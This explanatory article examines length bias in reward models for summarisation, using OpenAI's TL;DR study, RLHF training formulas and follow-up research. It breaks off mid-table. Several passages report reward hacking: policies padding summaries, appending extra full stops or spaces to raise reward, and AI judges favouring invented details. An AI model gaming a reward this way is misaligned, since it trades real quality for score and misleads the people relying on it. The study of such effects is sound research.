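# Length bias in summarisation reward models, and how to test for it with shorter equivalent phrases

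## Summaries, reward models and what "length bias" means

A reward model is a language model adapted to give a text a single score. Developers train it on judgements about which of two texts is better, then train another model, the policy, to write texts that score well. A summary's score should reflect its quality. A reward model has length bias if it scores a summary higher just for being longer, even though the summary contains no more information and reads no better. Training with such a reward model can teach the policy to pad its summaries. Length bias is hard to detect because longer summaries often do contain more information, and people often prefer them for that reason.

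### Three stages on one post

The standard test bed comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Many Reddit users end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary labelled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The TL;DR dataset contains about three million such posts with their summaries. OpenAI kept 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships.

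In one of these posts, a 20-year-old man is nervous about his first ever date, which is the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a summary of this post in three stages.

In the first stage, a language model trains on posts paired with their authors' summaries and learns to predict each summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The result is the supervised model. Its summary of the beach post has 25 words, compared with 21 in the author's own, and covers the date, the beach and the two questions. Imitation is limited because the training penalises departures from the author's text without distinguishing invented facts from harmless synonyms.

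The second stage brings in people. Labellers read a post and two summaries of it, which may come from different models or from the post's author, and choose the better one. To build the reward model, the OpenAI team took the supervised model, added a final layer that outputs one number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices. The training loss follows a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of summary $y$ of post $x$, $y_c$ for the summary the labeller chose and $y_r$ for the one the labeller rejected. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of the OpenAI work, give the loss as the average over all comparisons of

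$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward, $d$, into the probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring summary. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 0.5 gives 62%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen summary 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training reduces this loss by pushing the two scores towards the right order.

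This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every summary of the beach post would leave every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a score, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out. A summary that scores 3 on one post is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. Any test of length has to compare summaries of the same post.

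In the third stage, the policy starts from the supervised model. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. For the beach post, the trained policy wrote a 28-word summary. It included two facts that the supervised model had left out, that the date is tomorrow and that the pair will cycle. It also included "Thanks!", which gives no information about the post.

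The policy does not train on the score alone. The full objective, averaged over posts, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{sup}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{sup}}$ the supervised model. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the supervised model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to the sort that the reward model saw in its own training. Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ in their main runs.

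That price is low, and some arithmetic shows what it permits. The policy that maximises the objective gives each summary a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{sup}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For two summaries $a$ and $b$ of one post, then,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sup}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sup}}(b\mid x)}\;e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}.$$

Suppose $a$ scores 0.1 higher than $b$. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that labellers prefer $a$ 52.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same difference multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing $a$ rather than $b$ by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Training may not reach this optimum, but a fault in the reward model that barely affects predicted preferences can still substantially change the policy's behaviour.

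### Reward hacking

The KL penalty limits how far a policy can drift, but it doesn't correct the score. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without raising the quality that the reward should measure. The OpenAI team observed this when they trained policies against an early version of their reward model under progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers rated the summaries better at first, then worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

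Reward hacking has been formally defined in more than one way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Almost any imperfect reward is hackable under this definition. If policies may act at random, two reward functions that order the policies differently are unhackable only when one of them gives every policy the same value. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require the reward to correlate with true quality on the outputs of a base policy, which in RLHF is the supervised model. They define hacking as occurring when optimising that reward leaves true quality lower than the base policy's.

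A policy might learn to cover a post better but also to waste words, and still beat the supervised model overall. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count this as hacking, but the looser, everyday sense would count the wasted words. The looser sense is more useful for length, because people can object to padding even when the summary is better overall.

### Where reward models are still in use

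By 2026, the learned reward model is one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often check the answer directly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that recent work on open-ended tasks has turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time. An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades texts in place of a human rater. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades answers against rubrics.

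Microsoft AI (2026) still used a reward model built on human preferences to train MAI-Thinking-1 for helpfulness and safety, alongside AI judges and rules that a program can check. This reward model predicts ratings from 1 to 5 and does not use the Bradley–Terry loss, but it also gives each answer a single score, the probability of the top rating. The company reports that AI-judge rubrics tend to make answers longer, and it penalises answers whose length falls outside the usual range for the request. Reward models are also used outside RLHF, such as to choose the best of several drafts and to filter training data, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues note in *One Bias After Another* (2026).

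### Why length is hard to judge

A summary must be shorter than its source, but how much shorter depends on what the reader wants. A longer summary can cover more of the post but takes longer to read. Stiennon and colleagues treated this trade-off as part of the task and left labellers to judge it. Their instructions listed six qualities in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They warned labellers that there were no hard rules for trading one quality against another.

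One example is a comparison that the researchers picked out because it divided people. In the post being summarised, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress without her mother, who left when she was fourteen. She fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law, and she also has trouble with her bridal party. A 26-word summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. A 14-word summary says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. The longer summary covers more, but the researchers judged it inaccurate because she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. The shorter one is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labellers chose the longer summary and three chose the shorter.

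To keep length from dominating such judgements, the OpenAI team used only posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and defined the task as writing the best summary in fewer than 48 tokens. They also chose this range because summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, and because their trained policies tended to write close to the upper limit, so reference summaries of a few words would have left little to compare at equal length. Their reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 lower on average than the rest, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 against them. But if the reward model gives short summaries lower scores because they are short, that bias accounts for some of the gap.

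The length limits did not apply to all the summaries. Huang and colleagues measured those in the labellers' comparisons, from which the reward model learns, and found some as long as 169 tokens. The median was 32 tokens for chosen summaries and 30 for rejected ones. The longest of the authors' summaries had 53 tokens by the same count, rather than 48, because Huang and colleagues' software splits words slightly differently.

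Length affected the results even within the limits. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each preference from the two policies being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. When they used it to estimate preferences at equal lengths, the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries to the post authors' own fell by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. This adjustment removes the effect of everything that goes along with length, including both useful coverage and unnecessary words, so it doesn't show how much of the five points came from content people wanted.

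### Three claims about length

Much of the confusion about length comes from treating three different claims as one. To separate them, suppose a reward model gives a summary one point for each fact it reports from the beach post, counting "first date tomorrow" as a single fact, and ignores everything else.

| Summary | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First date tomorrow, need tips. | 5 | 2 |
| First date tomorrow at the beach, need tips. | 8 | 3 |
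| First date tomorrow, cycling to the beach with a girl from a festival, need tips. | 15 | 5 |
| First date tomorrow at the beach, would like to ask for some tips. | 13 | 3 |

Longer summaries tend to score higher in this table. This is a length correlation, a fact about a sample of texts and their scores. But the 8-word and 13-word summaries both score 3. They report the same facts, and the second only uses more words to ask for tips. This reward model scores summaries on their facts, regardless of word count, and the correlation arises because the summaries with more facts happen to be longer.

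Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put the same distinction in terms of cause and effect. With $R$ for the reward, a length correlation is the difference between two group averages,

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{long}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{short}],$$

whereas the effect of length is the average change in reward when one and the same text switches from a short version to a long one,

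$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{long version})-R(\text{short version})\big].$$

If length and content vary together, no amount of data turns the first expression into the second. For example, *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares methods for assessing quality. In 99.3% of its original human comparisons, the longer text was also the one constructed to be better, so a judge that only counted words would have agreed with a perfect judge in almost all of them.

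Comparing only summaries that people rate equally can reveal that a reward model disagrees with people, but not why. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic scores for translations, defines length bias as the average predicted quality at each length minus the true quality according to human assessors. If true quality is the same at every length, an unbiased score should not vary with length. Bias in this sense is a stronger claim than a correlation between length and score. But suppose readers rate the 8-word and 15-word summaries above equally, because the extra facts in the longer one make up for the quicker reading of the shorter one. The invented reward model still gives them 3 and 5, even though extra words in themselves do not raise the score. The model gives facts more weight than readers do, and trimming wordy phrases would not expose that fault.

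*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality a judge perceives into desirability, which includes qualities such as consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the text, which tends to grow with length. A judge may be right to reward information mass. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims to remove length bias, but acknowledges that people often rate thorough summaries above brief, vague ones. It leaves open whether the correct correlation between length and preference is zero.

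The remaining claim, and the only one that describes length bias in the strict sense, is that lengthening a given summary without changing its content or quality raises its reward. For example, the 26-word wedding summary contains the phrase "whether or not to try on wedding dresses", which means the same without "or not". If deleting those two words lowers the reward because the summary is shorter, the reward model is rewarding length. A labeller following OpenAI's instructions would rate the two versions equal or slightly prefer the shorter one, since the instructions give some weight to conciseness, so a higher score for the longer version is an error either way. Fein and colleagues set themselves a similar standard for answers to mathematics questions. Length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, though long and short answers may still score differently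 in general.

A reward model can have length bias even if its scores are not positively correlated with length. For example, a model might add a little to the score for every word and subtract a lot for every factual mistake. If the long summaries in a sample contain most of the mistakes, they may well score lower on average, and the bias will not show until someone scores the same summary written at two lengths.

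*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two ways to test for a preference for long texts. Researchers can reword a text to make it longer, which may also change its fluency or style, or they can compare separately generated texts, whose quality is hard to equalise. Deleting "or not" disturbs fluency and style less than rewriting a whole summary would, but the reward may still change because of the particular words deleted rather than the shorter length.

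## How a reward model comes to favour longer summaries

A reward model learns from labellers' choices between summaries, so a preference for longer ones may start with the labellers. Training can then weaken, reproduce or strengthen that preference.

### What labellers chose

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often their labellers' choices matched the rule "pick the longer summary". Choices unrelated to length would match it in about 50% of pairs. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a better model also writing more could not alone explain the result. They then checked the scores of two reward models, with 1.3 billion (1.3B) and 6.7 billion (6.7B) parameters, against the same rule.

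| Source of both summaries | Labellers | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B supervised model | 54.4% ± 1.3 | 52.6% ± 2.3 | 54.3% ± 2.3 |
| Reddit, 6.7B supervised model | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 59.5% ± 1.2 | 60.3% ± 1.1 |
| Reddit, 6.7B RLHF policy | 55.8% ± 2.2 | 62.0% ± 2.1 | 59.8% ± 2.2 |
| News, 6.7B supervised model | 62.4% ± 1.4 | 60.6% ± 1.3 | 64.7% ± 1.4 |

On Reddit posts, labellers chose the longer summary in 54% to 57% of pairs. This preference is weak, but the standard errors are small enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The reward models amplified the preference for length in some cases but not all. For summaries from the 6.7B supervised model, the larger reward model scored the longer one higher in 60.3% of pairs, 3.4 points above the labellers' rate. For summaries from the 1.3B model, the two rates were practically equal. On the other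 two sets, the larger reward model exceeded the labellers' rate by less than one and a half standard errors. On news, the smaller reward model favoured the longer summary less often than the labellers did.

Some amplification of the preference for length would occur even if a reward model learned the labellers' preferences perfectly. Suppose every labeller chooses the longer of two summaries 57% of the time, and nothing else affects the choice. The best-fitting reward model then gives the longer summary $\ln(0.57/0.43)$, or about 0.28, more reward. It correctly predicts that labellers will choose the longer summary 57% of the time, but it scores that summary higher in every pair. With OpenAI's KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$, that difference would multiply the optimal policy's odds of writing the longer summary by about 280.

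Real labels are noisy enough for this to matter, since two labellers agreed on only 71% of pairs of the 6.7B supervised model's summaries. Combining several votes should make a tendency that labellers share clearer. On the 1.3B model's summaries, the combined vote of three or more labellers matched the length rule 60.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for single labellers. But the combined figure has a standard error of four points, and the other sets have too few combined votes to show whether the difference is real.

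Labellers may favour longer summaries because they can cover more. When labellers rated summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, the models' overall scores correlated closely with their coverage scores. All the models scored high for coherence, so coherence scores did little to distinguish them.

### The first three sentences of a news article

The OpenAI team examined one preference for longer texts by hand. The CNN/DailyMail dataset pairs news articles with reference summaries, taken from the highlights that the news sites published alongside them. Labellers rated these references from 1 to 7, along with a trivial alternative called lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article. The lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters and a rating of 6.23, whereas the references averaged 314 characters and a rating of 5.54.

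A linear regression predicted that lead-3 would score 5.68 if its extracts averaged 314 characters, which would reduce the gap from 0.69 points to 0.14. But the adjustment depends on which summaries are used to estimate the slope. Ratings rose by 0.34 points per 100 characters among the lead-3 extracts, but by only 0.14 among the references. Lengthening the references to 475 characters at their own slope would raise their score to about 5.77 and leave a gap of 0.46. Depending on the slope, length and the factors that vary with it account for between a third and four fifths of the difference.

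The researchers also read a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, labellers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference, and their explanations made sense. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the highlights are written for readers who have seen the headline. Ten of the 20 contained information that was not in the article, so labellers had to treat it as invented.

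One article reports that a Dutch technology firm hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference summary, which scored 3, describes what the robots are made of and who created them but mentions neither the firm nor the event. The three sentences copied from the article scored 7, although half of their 54 words describe promotional models at trade shows in general. A 16-word summary by the 6.7B RLHF policy gave the main news in one sentence and scored 5, both overall and for coverage. The extract may have scored two points higher than this summary because the reader valued the extra background or because its length made it seem more thorough, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations.

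### From labels to scores

The training loss helps to explain why a reward model learns length easily. Suppose the score includes a term $w\,\ell(y)$, where $\ell(y)$ is the length of summary $y$ and the weight $w$ starts at zero. Let $\Delta$ be the length of the chosen summary minus that of the rejected one, and $d$ the difference in their scores. Each step of training on the Bradley–Terry loss moves $w$ in proportion to the average of

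$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\Delta.$$

If the scores start equal, $\sigma(d)$ is one half, and the first step changes the weight on length in proportion to half the average length difference between chosen and rejected summaries. If chosen summaries are longer on average, this step makes the weight positive. As the weight grows, pairs in which the shorter summary won push it down more strongly, and it settles where they balance the pairs that push it up.

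A real reward model has no single weight for length, but the example shows why a model learns such a crude property quickly. Almost every pair of summaries differs in length, so almost every pair contributes to the weight. Invented facts affect training only in the pairs that contain them, and the model has to compare a summary with the post to detect them.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this stage of training, though not on summaries. They trained reward models on three datasets:

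- WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions.
- Stack contains pairs of technical answers, with upvotes as the labels.
- RLCD contains replies in a dialogue, where the label comes from the instructions used to generate them. A language model wrote the preferred reply under a prompt for helpful output and the other under a prompt for unhelpful output.

The researchers measured the length correlation by generating eight answers to each question, correlating the answers' lengths with their rewards, and averaging the correlations over questions. They then repeated the measurement with reward models trained on balanced data. They balanced the data by discarding pairs until, for example, the preferred text was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter.

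| Dataset | Labels matching "pick the longer" | Length correlation | Length correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The percentages and the correlations are different kinds of measure, so a jump from 55.7% to 0.72 does not by itself show that training went wrong. As in the 57% example, a weak tendency in noisy labels can produce rewards that follow length exactly. The order of the datasets is more informative, because WebGPT's labels favoured length least but its reward model had the strongest length correlation. That reward model agreed with only 61.5% of held-out labels, less than six points better than always picking the longer answer, so it had apparently learned little besides length.

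Singhal and colleagues found that policies trained on these rewards gained much of their reward by writing longer text. They also looked for the cause of the length bias in individual training pairs. They trained reward models for five passes through the data and, after every pass except the first, recorded each pair's confidence, which is the preferred text's score minus the other text's score. The average confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the models learned little from them.

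The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and calculated how often the preferred text in each group was the longer one. The proportion rose steadily with confidence. The preferred text was usually longer when a model was confidently right and shorter when it was confidently wrong, so in both cases the model had usually scored the longer text higher. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small number of "easy" pairs, which the length rule gets right, have an outsized effect on training, while the model learns little from the rest.

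The researchers' own follow-up only partly supports the idea that easy pairs are the main source of the length correlation. They retrained the reward models on roughly half the data, dropping the easy pairs and keeping the low-confidence ones. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. If the easy pairs were the main source, removing them should have lowered the correlation more on all three.

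Balancing almost eliminated the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but it also reduced agreement with held-out labels. Agreement fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely above chance, and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. Part of that drop may come from having fewer training pairs.

On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias there is harder to remove, but the model may instead have learned to reward a useful property that is more common in longer replies, such as specific advice. Balancing stops length from predicting the label but does not remove such properties, so a model that rewards them would still tend to score longer replies higher. The balanced RLCD model still agreed with 73.1% of labels, which means it had learned something other than word count.

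A change that did not target length worked more evenly. The researchers added pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above an answer to a different question. Correlations with length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and agreement with held-out labels stayed the same or rose slightly. The added pairs made whether an answer addresses the question another easy property for the models to learn. This fits the idea that reward models rely on length most when they can learn little else from the labels.

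The training method does not in itself favour long texts. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements about which replies were less harmful, and a short refusal is often the safest reply. That model's length correlation was about −0.3, meaning it tended to favour shorter replies.

### When an AI judge supplies the labels

Developers can replace the labellers with an AI judge and train the reward model on its choices, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the judge's preference probabilities as a proxy for people's, so it matters how bias in the proxy affects later training. For length, the effect depends on whether the judge favours long summaries more than people do.

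Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI and human labels on the TL;DR dataset. Google's PaLM 2 model read each post with two summaries from OpenAI's collection, explained in writing which was better, and then gave a probability for each. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because even the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs. A sample prompt for the explanation lists coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, but not conciseness, which OpenAI had included in its instructions to labellers.

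The judge agreed with human labellers on 78% of the pairs they had labelled confidently. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI labels and one on the human labels, then trained a policy against each. Summaries from the supervised model averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 for the policy trained on AI labels and 161 for the policy trained on human labels, increases of 24% and 22%. People preferred the two policies to the supervised model in 71% and 73% of comparisons, respectively. Using a regression like OpenAI's, the estimated rates at equal length were 59% and 61%, so more than half of each policy's lead over 50% was associated with length.

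The similar lengths suggest that the AI labels favoured longer summaries about as much as the human labels did. This evidence is indirect, because the length of a trained policy's summaries also depends on the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Counting how often the judge chooses the longer summary, as OpenAI did for its labellers, would measure its preference for length directly.

Both policies also tended to end their summaries with extra full stops or spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking and removed these characters before the human evaluation. They lengthen a summary without adding content, but the reward may have risen for a reason other than length.

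*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* directly measured how length affects preferences between chat answers. GPT-4 answered 805 questions within set word limits, then compared these answers with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of comparisons. The win rate rose to 47% at 355 words, 63% at 541 and 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913.

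People who judged similar comparisons favoured detail about as strongly as GPT-4 did. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for concise answers, these won 16% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and 11% of those judged by people. When they asked for detailed answers, the win rates were about 50 points higher, at 66% and 62%. The human judges were 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models, so other readers might favour detail less.

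Ten widely used reward models all gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise answers the lowest. Two of them were trained partly on OpenAI's summary comparisons. But these results are for answers to questions, where a reader may want all the available detail, while a summary has to leave most of it out.

### Information or length?

*Explaining Length Bias* attributes most of the effect of length to information. The best evidence is that longer answers usually lost when they were no more informative, whereas a judge that only counted words would have chosen them. GPT-4's answer repeated three times lost to a single copy more often than it won, and answers that the researchers had asked GPT-4 to fill with broad, unrelated details lost heavily.

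These tests rule out a crude preference for length but not a subtle one. A judge could penalise an answer repeated three times, which is obviously defective, and still give some credit for a few unnecessary words. The study's measure of information is also weak, because it is an entropy calculated from the text and depends on length by definition. It rises with both word count and win rate, so we can't tell from it whether the judge responds to information or to length. One example in the study does separate them. For a question about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred the shorter one.

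Holding length fixed while varying information is a better test of whether information matters. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to AI judges that compare answers to questions about images. In one example, the question asks for a park's name, which the image does not show. The judge chose an answer with an invented name over one that acknowledged the name was not shown, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image did not show it.

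Zou and colleagues took each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and subtracted its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative one. On one benchmark, the difference was 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. When they equalised the answers' lengths, the differences were still 44.6 and 33.7 points. Length cannot explain a gap between answers of equal length, so these judges responded to apparent information, even when it was false.

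The researchers conclude that the preference for information is the root cause of length bias, but their result does not establish this. The gap shrank by 14 points for GPT-4o and 7 for Gemini. This could be because length also has an effect of its own, or equally because equalising the lengths made the answers more alike in content. Testing whether length has its own effect requires the opposite experiment, in which the information stays the same and the number of words changes.

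Older automatic metrics for summaries can favour longer ones even when quality cannot explain the preference. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, tested 14 such metrics, including several versions of ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases that a summary shares with a reference. They grouped summaries by the lengths of the article and the reference to control for both, then shuffled the summaries among the articles. A summary of the wrong article is useless at any length, so quality could not explain any remaining preference for longer summaries.

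Several metrics still gave longer summaries higher scores after the summaries were shuffled. On news articles, an increase of ten percentiles in summary length raised the simplest ROUGE score by 0.72 points out of 100 before shuffling and by 0.46 afterwards. On Reddit posts from the collection behind the TL;DR dataset, the increase was 0.32 before and 0.30 after, so almost none of it came from longer summaries being better. A longer text has more chances to share words with any reference. By contrast, BERTScore, which compares meanings through a language model's internal representations, gave shuffled summaries lower scores as their length increased.

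Researchers could test a reward model by shuffling summaries in the same way. But a good reward model should give every mismatched summary a very low score, and length might affect those scores differently from the scores of summaries that fit their posts. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a few words in a summary of the right post while keeping its meaning the same.

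## The 2020 OpenAI test: human edits that shortened or lengthened summaries

OpenAI ran a similar early test in 2020, although its edits aimed to improve the summaries rather than preserve their meaning. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to make small improvements to summaries written by either a post's author or a supervised model. A different labeller then chose between the original and the edited version without knowing which was which. The researchers also recorded which version each of their two reward models scored higher.

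The paper's appendix gives the percentage of pairs in which the edited version won:

| Effect of the edit on length | Labellers | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

The averages in the last row imply that about 24% of the edits shortened the summary, so labellers trying to improve a summary usually made it longer. Always picking the longer version would have matched the labellers' choices in about 73% of all pairs, not far below the 6.7B reward model's 76.7%. The overall results are therefore weak evidence about length bias, and it is more useful to compare the results for edits that shortened summaries with those for edits that lengthened them.

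### Comparing the gaps

The 6.7B reward model favoured the edited version 23.2 points more often when the edit lengthened the summary than when it shortened it. This gap doesn't establish length bias, because the lengthening edits may simply have been better. The labellers' choices suggest that they were, with a gap of 12.4 points. If the labellers' gap reflects the difference in quality, subtracting it leaves the part that quality does not explain:

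$$(89.2-66.0)-(88.6-76.2)=23.2-12.4=10.8 \text{ points}.$$

Random mistakes would not produce this excess, because a reward model that made more of them than the labellers would choose fewer edits of both kinds. The 6.7B model chose shortening edits 10.2 points less often than the labellers, but lengthening edits 0.6 points more often. These figures fit a shortfall of 4.8 points on all edits, plus a length effect that lowers the rate for shortening edits by another 5.4 points and raises the rate for lengthening edits by 5.4.

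The 1.3B model has the same gap of 23.2 points, and so the same excess over the labellers, but its general shortfall is greater, at 7.2 points. The larger model was therefore better at identifying improvements, but its bias towards the longer version was just as large.

Length also affected the model's preferences more than the labellers' when measured in odds, a useful check because percentages near 100% can hide differences. The 6.7B model's odds of favouring the edited version were 4.3 times as high for lengthening edits as for shortening ones, compared with 2.4 times for the labellers.

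The main text of the paper gives slightly different figures. The 6.7B model favours shortening edits in 62.6% of pairs and the labellers in 76.4%, a difference of 13.8 points rather than 10.2. The main text gives no separate figures for lengthening edits, but the overall rates are 82.8% for the model and 84.1% for the labellers. If 24% of the edits were again shortening ones, the excess would be about 16 points. The labellers' figures also differ between the two places, so a different version of the reward model can't fully explain the discrepancy. The excess has the same sign in both sets of figures, and the smaller one is safer to quote.

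The number of edits is a bigger uncertainty. Stiennon and colleagues describe the dataset as small, and their table has no counts or standard errors. With 100 shortening edits and about three times as many lengthening ones, the 10.8-point excess would have a standard error of six or seven points, so it could plausibly be due to chance. With 400 shortening edits, the standard error would be a little over three points and the result would be fairly secure. The released data can't settle this, because only five of its comparisons involve a human editor, according to Huang and colleagues' count by source.

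### What the labellers' choices control for

The labellers are a good control in one respect, because OpenAI trained the reward models on their choices. A difference between the models and the labellers is therefore a failure to learn those preferences rather than a difference in taste between two groups of people.

But shortening and lengthening edits may improve a summary in different ways. The supervised model's summary of the beach post left out that the date is tomorrow, so an editor could improve it by adding "tomorrow". Deleting "Thanks!" from the RLHF policy's summary would be a smaller improvement. Other deletions matter much more, such as removing a claim that the post does not support. OpenAI's instructions for rating summaries from 1 to 7 capped the accuracy score at 5 if a summary contained even one such claim.

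Recognising that an edit has removed a false claim requires checking the summary against the post. If many shortening edits removed false claims, and the reward models were poor at detecting them, the models would undervalue those edits even without a length bias. The labellers' gap corrects for how much better the edits of each kind were, but not for how hard the improvements were for a reward model to detect.

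OpenAI's test compared versions on overall quality, but separate ratings for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness would help to distinguish these explanations. With such ratings for each edit, researchers could check whether the reward models undervalue cuts that only make a summary more concise. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) rate summaries on these three qualities in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, and still list verbosity among the common faults of summaries by language models.

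Subtracting the labellers' gap may also hide some of the reward model's length bias. Labellers slightly favoured longer summaries in ordinary comparisons. If part of that preference had nothing to do with quality, it would widen their gap in this test too, and subtracting the gap would remove some length bias along with the difference in quality. The 10.8 points measure how much more the reward model favoured length than the labellers did, which may be less than its full preference for length unrelated to quality.

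If the reward model and the labellers had each favoured the edited version at the rates in the table, but independently of each other, they would have agreed on 58.4% of shortening edits and 80.3% of lengthening edits. The 6.7B model actually agreed with labellers on 65.5% and 80.2%. The comparison is approximate because these figures leave out pairs on which the labeller was uncertain, but it suggests that the reward model could partly predict which cuts people would reject, and could not predict which additions they would reject. The model may have scored additions highly regardless of their content. Or the labellers may have rejected so few good additions, and those mostly by mistake, that there was no pattern to predict.

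A phrase-substitution test avoids much of this difficulty because its edits should leave quality unchanged, so the two versions should score nearly the same. In OpenAI's test, the edited version should usually win, and only the labellers' choices indicate how often it should. The results also count which version won, not how much the reward changed, so they can't show how much reward a policy would gain from each extra word.

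### Single words can move the reward

Some of the edits are listed with the resulting change in reward. One summary said that a girl had told the writer she "loved" him. A labeller changed the word to "liked", and the reward rose by 0.82, enough to raise the predicted preference for the edited version from 50% to 69%. In another summary, replacing "a guy" with "my ex" raised the reward by 0.69. The reward model also made mistakes. In a summary about a friend who smashed the writer's phone, a labeller corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", and the reward fell by 0.64.

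None of these edits changed the number of words. Their effects are larger than usual because the researchers drew them at random from small edits that moved the reward by more than 0.5. The edits also changed the meaning, so a good reward model should score the edited summaries differently. Even so, they show that the choice of a single word can change the reward substantially, so one phrase substitution can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the new words.

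### Summaries built to be worse

The OpenAI team also tested the reward models on pairs constructed so that one summary was worse than the other. The table shows how often each model scored the better summary higher. An ideal reward model would do so in nearly every pair.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
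| Three random sentences from the post, in order | Same sentences, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Post's title | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Author's summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Author's summary | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Author's summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Author's summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

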